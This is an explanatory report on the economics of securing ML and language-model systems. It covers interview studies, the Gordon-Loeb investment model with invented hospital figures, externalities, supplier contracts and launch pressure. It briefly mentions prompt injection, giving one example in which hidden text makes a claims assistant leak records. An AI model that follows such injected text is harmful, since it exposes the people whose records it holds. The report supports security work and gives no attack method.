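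Three of the five samples probably leaned towards people or organisations with an interest in security, yet all three contained many people who lacked knowledge, tools or training. Biased samples alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the findings. The exact percentages are much less reliable, and interviews with 15 or 21 people are better evidence that an obstacle exists than of how common it is.

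Banks, hospitals and armed forces are poorly represented in these studies. Siva Kumar and colleagues included two banks, five healthcare organisations and four government bodies, which is too few to compare sectors. All three healthcare participants in the start-up study worked for the same company. Mink and colleagues interviewed one person who had worked in banking and two who had worked on defence projects, but nobody who reported working in healthcare.

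One of the two defence participants was the clear exception in that study. This data scientist at a defence intelligence agency saw attacks on ML "all the time" and had colleagues who specialised in ML security. Even there, the team usually had to raise the issue because clients did not ask for protection. One person can't represent the armed forces, but the account fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that organisations expecting to be targets have more safeguards.

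Newer interviews concentrate on language models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on 25 interviews with staff who had experience with language models and worked at security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The paper compares six earlier studies of AI in such centres, only two of which covered generative AI, each at a single organisation. Researchers therefore still know little about how the people who would have to notice an attack deal with these models.

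*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 senior leaders in Australian communications, energy and water companies, conducted between December 2025 and April 2026. It treats shadow AI as a failure of governance and not only of individual behaviour. Senior leaders can explain who is supposed to approve a tool, but they may not know which tools their staff hide from them. Interviews with leaders and staff at the same organisation would show where their accounts differ.

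Large organisations may be reluctant to allow such interviews. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinational companies, and both refused after internal risk assessments.

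## Why do costs, contracts and deadlines work against a review?

Managers who know that their ML system could be attacked may still decide not to examine it, because they have to pay for a review now, while much of the benefit may come later or go to other people.

### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, work out how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, interprets such a set broadly enough to include algorithms, so the method can also apply to an ML system. The firm chooses its spending z to minimise

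z + S(z)L,

where S(z) is the chance that an attack succeeds and L is the potential loss. L is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage a successful one would do. One of the functions that Gordon and Loeb consider gives

S(z) = v / (1 + z/100,000),

where v is the chance of success with no extra spending. The first $100,000 halves this chance, and another $100,000 reduces it to a third. The total cost is lowest when one more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens at

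z = √(100,000 × vL) − 100,000.

If the result is negative, the firm should spend nothing. The table applies the formula to a hospital's letter-sorting model, with invented figures.

| What the managers assume | v | L | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack in five would succeed | 0.2 | $10 million | $347,000 | $447,000 |
| One attack in a hundred would succeed | 0.01 | $10 million | $0 | $100,000 |
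| One in five would succeed, and harm to patients counts | 0.2 | $50 million | $900,000 | $1 million |

If the managers believe that v is 0.01 but it is really 0.2, they spend nothing and the hospital's expected loss is $2 million. They can make the same mistake by assuming that attackers are unlikely to bother. If they put the chance of an attack at one in twenty when it is almost certain, they calculate L as $500,000 instead of about $10 million and again spend nothing.

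The formula for spending on protection can also be used to value a review. Suppose the managers think there is a 90% chance that v is 0.01 and a 10% chance that it is 0.2. Without a review, they have to budget for the average, and their expected total cost is about $241,000. If a reviewer could tell them the true figure first, the expected cost would fall to about $169,000. The review is therefore worth about $71,000 to them, even though they expect it to find little. Managers who feel certain that v is 0.01 would see no value in it.

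Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat, a single period, no fixed costs and a firm that cares only about average losses. They exclude catastrophic losses and national assets, so their method is a poor guide to how much to spend on securing a weapon's object detector.

Their best-known result is that, for two families of functions, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of vL, the expected loss without protection. Willemson disproved this as a general rule in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. With other functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, the best level can be as high as 50%, and relaxing one technical condition raises this to almost 100%. Willemson also sees no reason to assume that the two families describe any real system, and notes that the method ignores how security spending raises an attacker's costs. The hospital's figures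 therefore show whether each assumption raises or lowers the budget, but a real hospital can't use them to decide how much to spend.

### Harm that falls on other people

In the hospital example, patients bear $40 million of the $50 million loss. If the hospital spends $347,000 instead of $900,000, its own expected costs fall by about $306,000, but patients' expected losses rise by about $989,000. The hospital is therefore better off with the smaller budget, even though it raises the expected cost to the hospital and patients combined.

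In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the original method to include harm to others. They found that this harm raises the best level of spending for society by at most 37% of the expected loss to others. In the hospital example, the rise is about 7%. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that harm to others may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private firms.

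Card fraud provides some evidence. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reports that US banks generally had to refund a disputed payment unless they could show the customer was trying to cheat. UK banks usually avoided refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure, so the customer had to be mistaken or lying. Yet UK banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think their staff became careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

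The two countries may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. It also doesn't fully match the hospital example. The banks that bore less of the loss did not spend less on security, so a regulator who looked only at security budgets would have missed the problem.

Testing can also benefit organisations that don't pay for it. Suppose 50 banks use the same supplier's model, a thorough test costs $60,000, and the resulting repair is worth $20,000 to each bank. Together the banks would gain $1 million from the repair, but a bank that paid for the whole test itself would lose $40,000. They could share the cost, but each would do better if the others paid.

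### Buyers who cannot recognise a secure product

The economist George Akerlof explained a similar problem with the example of used cars. In Anderson and Moore's version, a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, called lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average of $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons remain on sale, so the price falls to about $1,000.

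Suppose two companies offer hospitals a note-taking assistant. One has spent $400,000 on adversarial testing and repairs, and charges more to recover the money. Both call their products secure. A hospital that can't check these claims has no reason to pay the higher price, so the careful company loses sales or stops testing. The other company may believe its own claim, because suppliers often don't know how secure their software is, as Anderson and Moore point out.

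*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a theoretical paper from the Bank of Canada, reaches a similar conclusion about firms that protect their clients from attacks. Clients can't see what a firm spends on security, so firms spend too little, though they may try to signal how much they spend. In this analysis, a regulator can correct the problem by setting a minimum level of spending or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses.

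Suppliers also seem to worry less about attacks than their customers do. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 35% of 142 AI suppliers cited "adversarial & AI-driven cyber threats" as a leading risk, compared with 50% of 342 financial firms and 57% of 127 regulators. This label combines attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI, and the accompanying discussion is mostly about the second kind, so the figures don't measure concern about evasion or poisoning. In random samples of this size, chance could explain the gap between firms and regulators, but probably not the one between suppliers and firms.

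The researchers write that the differences "may reflect roles and incentives". Suppliers' lower concern did not extend to data integrity and models that drift out of date, which worried 54% of them, the same share as regulators and more than the 42% of financial firms. Customers will probably notice when a model becomes less accurate, but not that an attacker could fool it, so suppliers have more reason to worry about accuracy. However, some suppliers may be confident with good reason because they have tested their products.

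### Contracts without audit rights

A buyer who doubts a supplier's claims could inspect the product if the contract allowed it. At the large firms it examined, the Australian regulator APRA found "limited evidence" of specific contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling. Each missing term makes a security review harder:

- Without audit rights, a bank may see only the supplier's summary of its tests and may lack permission to attack the product itself.
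- Without notice of updates, the bank can't tell when its last test went out of date.
- Without incident notification, it may never learn that somebody attacked another customer's system.
- Without notice of changes to data handling, it may not know who can now read or alter the text that the model receives.

Some buyers are in a weak position to demand these terms. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI and that few had tested a way to switch providers. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said contract negotiations were slow because AI suppliers varied in how well they knew the rules for regulated firms. Some thought the market would eventually produce minimum standards. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree on them.

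A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. An insurer may have the right to audit the company that sells its claims assistant, but not the developer of the assistant's language model. APRA expects firms to track these more distant suppliers, though it acknowledges they are often hard to see.

Regulators, financial firms and suppliers also disagree about who should be responsible when AI causes harm. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of firms and 16% of suppliers did. Firms and suppliers most often preferred to decide case by case. A bank and its supplier have little reason to pay for a test if each expects the other to pay for a failure.

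Governments can pressure suppliers in ways that individual buyers can't. The UK has a regime to regulate companies that supply key infrastructure to the financial system. In April 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under this regime by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused".

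### Launch dates and paperwork

Delaying a launch for a security review can cost more than the review itself. Suppose a new loan assistant would save a bank $100,000 a week, and a $60,000 review would postpone its launch by six weeks. The delay would cost $600,000, ten times as much as the review. Testing during development would avoid most of the delay, but the bank would have to plan the tests before setting a launch date.

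The project manager's interests may also differ from the bank's. A manager who earns a bonus for launching in June may have changed jobs by the time anyone attacks the assistant. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they did not model conflicts of interest between senior managers and security chiefs.

Software companies have long released products first and fixed them later. Anderson and Moore call this approach, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational in many markets because customers reward new features and early release. Organisations without competitors can behave similarly. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, put adoption before security controls.

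At the AI Consortium's February 2026 meeting, one suggestion was that financial firms were investing quickly because they saw an advantage in being first. Other members doubted that being first matters as much in finance as in technology. Members also noted that pressure to adopt AI quickly may make it hard for smaller firms to develop governance and skills in time.

Organisations that are cautious about AI do not necessarily test it either. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said their risk teams may be cautious because they lack skills or want to be able to show that they fully comply with supervisors' expectations. A supervisor can easily check that a document exists, but needs specialist knowledge to judge whether a tester attacked a model properly. A bank with only one ML security specialist may therefore have that person work on documents rather than tests. The rise from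 37% to 64% in the share of organisations with a process for assessing AI tools could partly reflect such paperwork.

APRA saw a similar problem in how firms handled staff use of AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, firms relied mainly on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards, and lacked technical restrictions to prevent it. Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture warned that relying on self-reporting can create a "false sense of security", MeriTalk reports.

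### Faults that nobody wants to find

A manager may also avoid a review because its findings would create new duties. Once a tester has reported that hidden text can make a claims assistant leak records, the insurer has to fix the problem, restrict the assistant or justify doing neither. In a lawsuit, the report could show that managers knew about the problem. Direct evidence of this motive is scarce, partly because few managers would admit to it in an interview.

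The security researcher Eric Rescorla made a more respectable argument for leaving some faults alone. He argued that if software has many undiscovered flaws, removing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, while publishing the repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Anderson and Moore describe later studies of the operating system FreeBSD that weaken this argument. Researchers were likely to rediscover the same flaws independently, and they disclosed new ones in the system's unchanged core at a falling rate over six years.

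Language models may fit Rescorla's argument better than FreeBSD does, because attackers can keep rewording an injected instruction. Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions has a similar implication, because it treats very vulnerable systems as extremely expensive to protect. In their example with a potential loss of $400,000, the best amount to spend is zero once the vulnerability, v, exceeds about 0.7.

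With the same function and a potential loss of $10 million, however, spending nothing is best only when v exceeds about 0.99, so the argument is much weaker for systems that could do serious harm. A review may also lead to a remedy that leaves the model unchanged, such as removing the assistant's ability to send email. Without the review, an insurer would not know it needed that remedy.

### When not looking is sensible

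Members of the AI Consortium suggested that financial firms currently use AI mainly for lower-risk tasks with modest returns. For a small system, the fixed cost of a review can exceed its benefit. With v = 0.2 and L = $1 million, the best amount to spend under the first formula is about $41,000, which reduces the total expected cost by about $17,000. If it also costs $20,000 to give testers a copy of the system and a safe place to run it, the firm is better off spending nothing.

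Organisations should also use scarce money and specialists where they reduce the expected loss most, which may not be on the most vulnerable system. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two projects, each costing $100,000. Multi-factor authentication would cut the yearly chance of a $20 million ransomware attack from 10% to 4%, saving an average of $1.2 million a year. Adversarial testing and repairs would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million attack on a machine learning model from 5% to 2%, saving an average of $150,000 a year. Both projects would save more than they cost, but the hospital should fund multi-factor authentication first.

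These arguments depend on a reasonable estimate of the potential loss. Managers who left harm to patients out of the estimate, or never asked which records an assistant can open, have not shown that the system is low-risk. The estimate can also go out of date. Consortium members suggested that firms may move towards riskier uses with higher returns, and connecting a harmless search tool to customer files raises the potential loss even if the model stays the same. A manager who decides against a review should therefore record the reason and which changes would require a new decision.

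### What has made organisations look

The best evidence that outside pressure works comes from ordinary software. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Arora and colleagues, who found that suppliers fixed vulnerabilities faster when somebody disclosed them publicly. Attacks increased, but reported vulnerabilities fell over time. Publishing flaws in AI products might have a similar effect, though weaknesses in a language model are often harder to repair.

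Publicised events can also get senior managers' attention. After Anthropic launched Mythos, an AI model that is good at finding software flaws, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said the company may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal. Australian firms told the regulator APRA that they needed a step change in their cyber practices. But the concern was mainly about attackers using AI against ordinary software, so a bank could respond by repairing its software faster without ever testing whether its own fraud model can withstand an attack.

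Supervisors and auditors have obtained promises, but there is little evidence yet that organisations are testing more. In its April 2026 letter, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but expected "a significant improvement". The Department of Agriculture aimed to complete its reforms between June and December 2026, according to MeriTalk. Somebody would have to examine the same organisations again to find out whether either intervention worked.

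Procurement rules could help by giving buyers a reason to renegotiate. In *APRA's AI letter* (2026), the law firm MinterEllison advised clients to bring contracts with key AI providers into line with APRA's rules for important suppliers before the 1 July 2026 deadline. The firm recommended inspection rights and notice of model updates. It also told clients to monitor and enforce the terms, which matters because an inspection right can reveal weaknesses only if a bank uses it.

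Insurers could in principle charge organisations less if they test their systems. In 2006, Anderson and Moore considered the cyber-insurance market underdeveloped, partly because one flaw in widely used software can cause losses at many insured firms at once. Their account is too old to show what insurers now require, but the same difficulty applies to language models. An attack that works on one customer's assistant may work on thousands of others, and an insurer would then face all the claims together.

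### Telling ignorance from incentive

If organisations neglect testing mainly out of ignorance, training and free tools should increase it even when costs and duties stay the same. If incentives matter more, testing should increase when organisations expect to pay for a failure or explain why they didn't test, even without training.

A regulator could compare these explanations in 120 similar firms. It would choose 40 at random to receive training and testing tools, and warn another 40 that inspectors will ask for a dated test report in a year. The other 40 would receive neither. After a year, inspectors would look for adequate reports in all three groups. If 40% of the trained firms had one, compared with 10% of the firms that received neither, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A rise only among the warned firms would point to incentives, while a rise in both groups would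 suggest that both obstacles matter.

Researchers could also compare systems within one bank. If the same team tests models whose failures cost the bank money but not those whose failures mainly hurt customers, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, though the team may have more experience with one kind of attack than another. Researchers could then check the bank's risk register, its list of known dangers. If prompt injection has been on it for a year and nobody has tested for it, the managers knew about the problem, and an interviewer can ask them what prevented a test.
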